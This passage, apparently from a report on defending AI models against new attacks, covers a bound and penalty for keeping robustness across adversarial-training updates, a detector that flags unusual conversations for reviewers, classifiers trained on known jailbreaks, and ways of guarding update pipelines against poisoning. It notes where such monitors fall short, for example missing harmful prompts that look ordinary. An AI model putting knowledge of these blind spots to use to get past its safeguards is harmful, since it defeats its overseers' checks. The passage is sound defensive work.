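where D₁ and D₂ are the greatest distances by which each attack can move the model's output for a given image, and M limits how fast the loss can change. Unlike the earlier variation bound, this one doesn't require one attack to include the other. D₂ is still unknown while the second attack is unknown, but the developer can measure it once the attack appears.

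The bound is a reason to penalise these distances both in the original training and in every later update. The penalty improved protection against attacks the model had not yet been trained on when used in the original training, and reduced the loss of protection against old attacks when used in updates. Over a sequence of attacks, it raised accuracy against the worst of three by 5.48%. These attacks all make limited changes to a picture, so the result may not carry over to language models, where an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

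Attack-agnostic detectors can also help people notice new attacks, which they must do before they can respond quickly. Sangfor's search for new harms measures a conversation's average distance from the ten most similar ones in the training data, and flags the conversation if that distance is above the 99th percentile for the training data itself. Because the search only alerts reviewers, more false alarms are acceptable than with a filter. It would work best alongside a check of the answers for harmful content, since it will miss harmful prompts that look ordinary.

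Anthropic already combines the approaches to some extent. Its classifiers rely on both a written description of harm and known attacks, including the technique that got past Fable 5.

Developers who combine the approaches need to choose carefully which attacks to train on. Ming and colleagues keep a human check before each update because it makes the system hard to poison, even though it takes time. They also release an update only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Clymer and colleagues would keep their hired attackers' prompts out of the training data, except where routine patching picks them up, so that the safeguards don't become specialised in stopping those particular people. Training on every attack a developer finds will improve the filter, but it will leave no unseen attacks for testing it.
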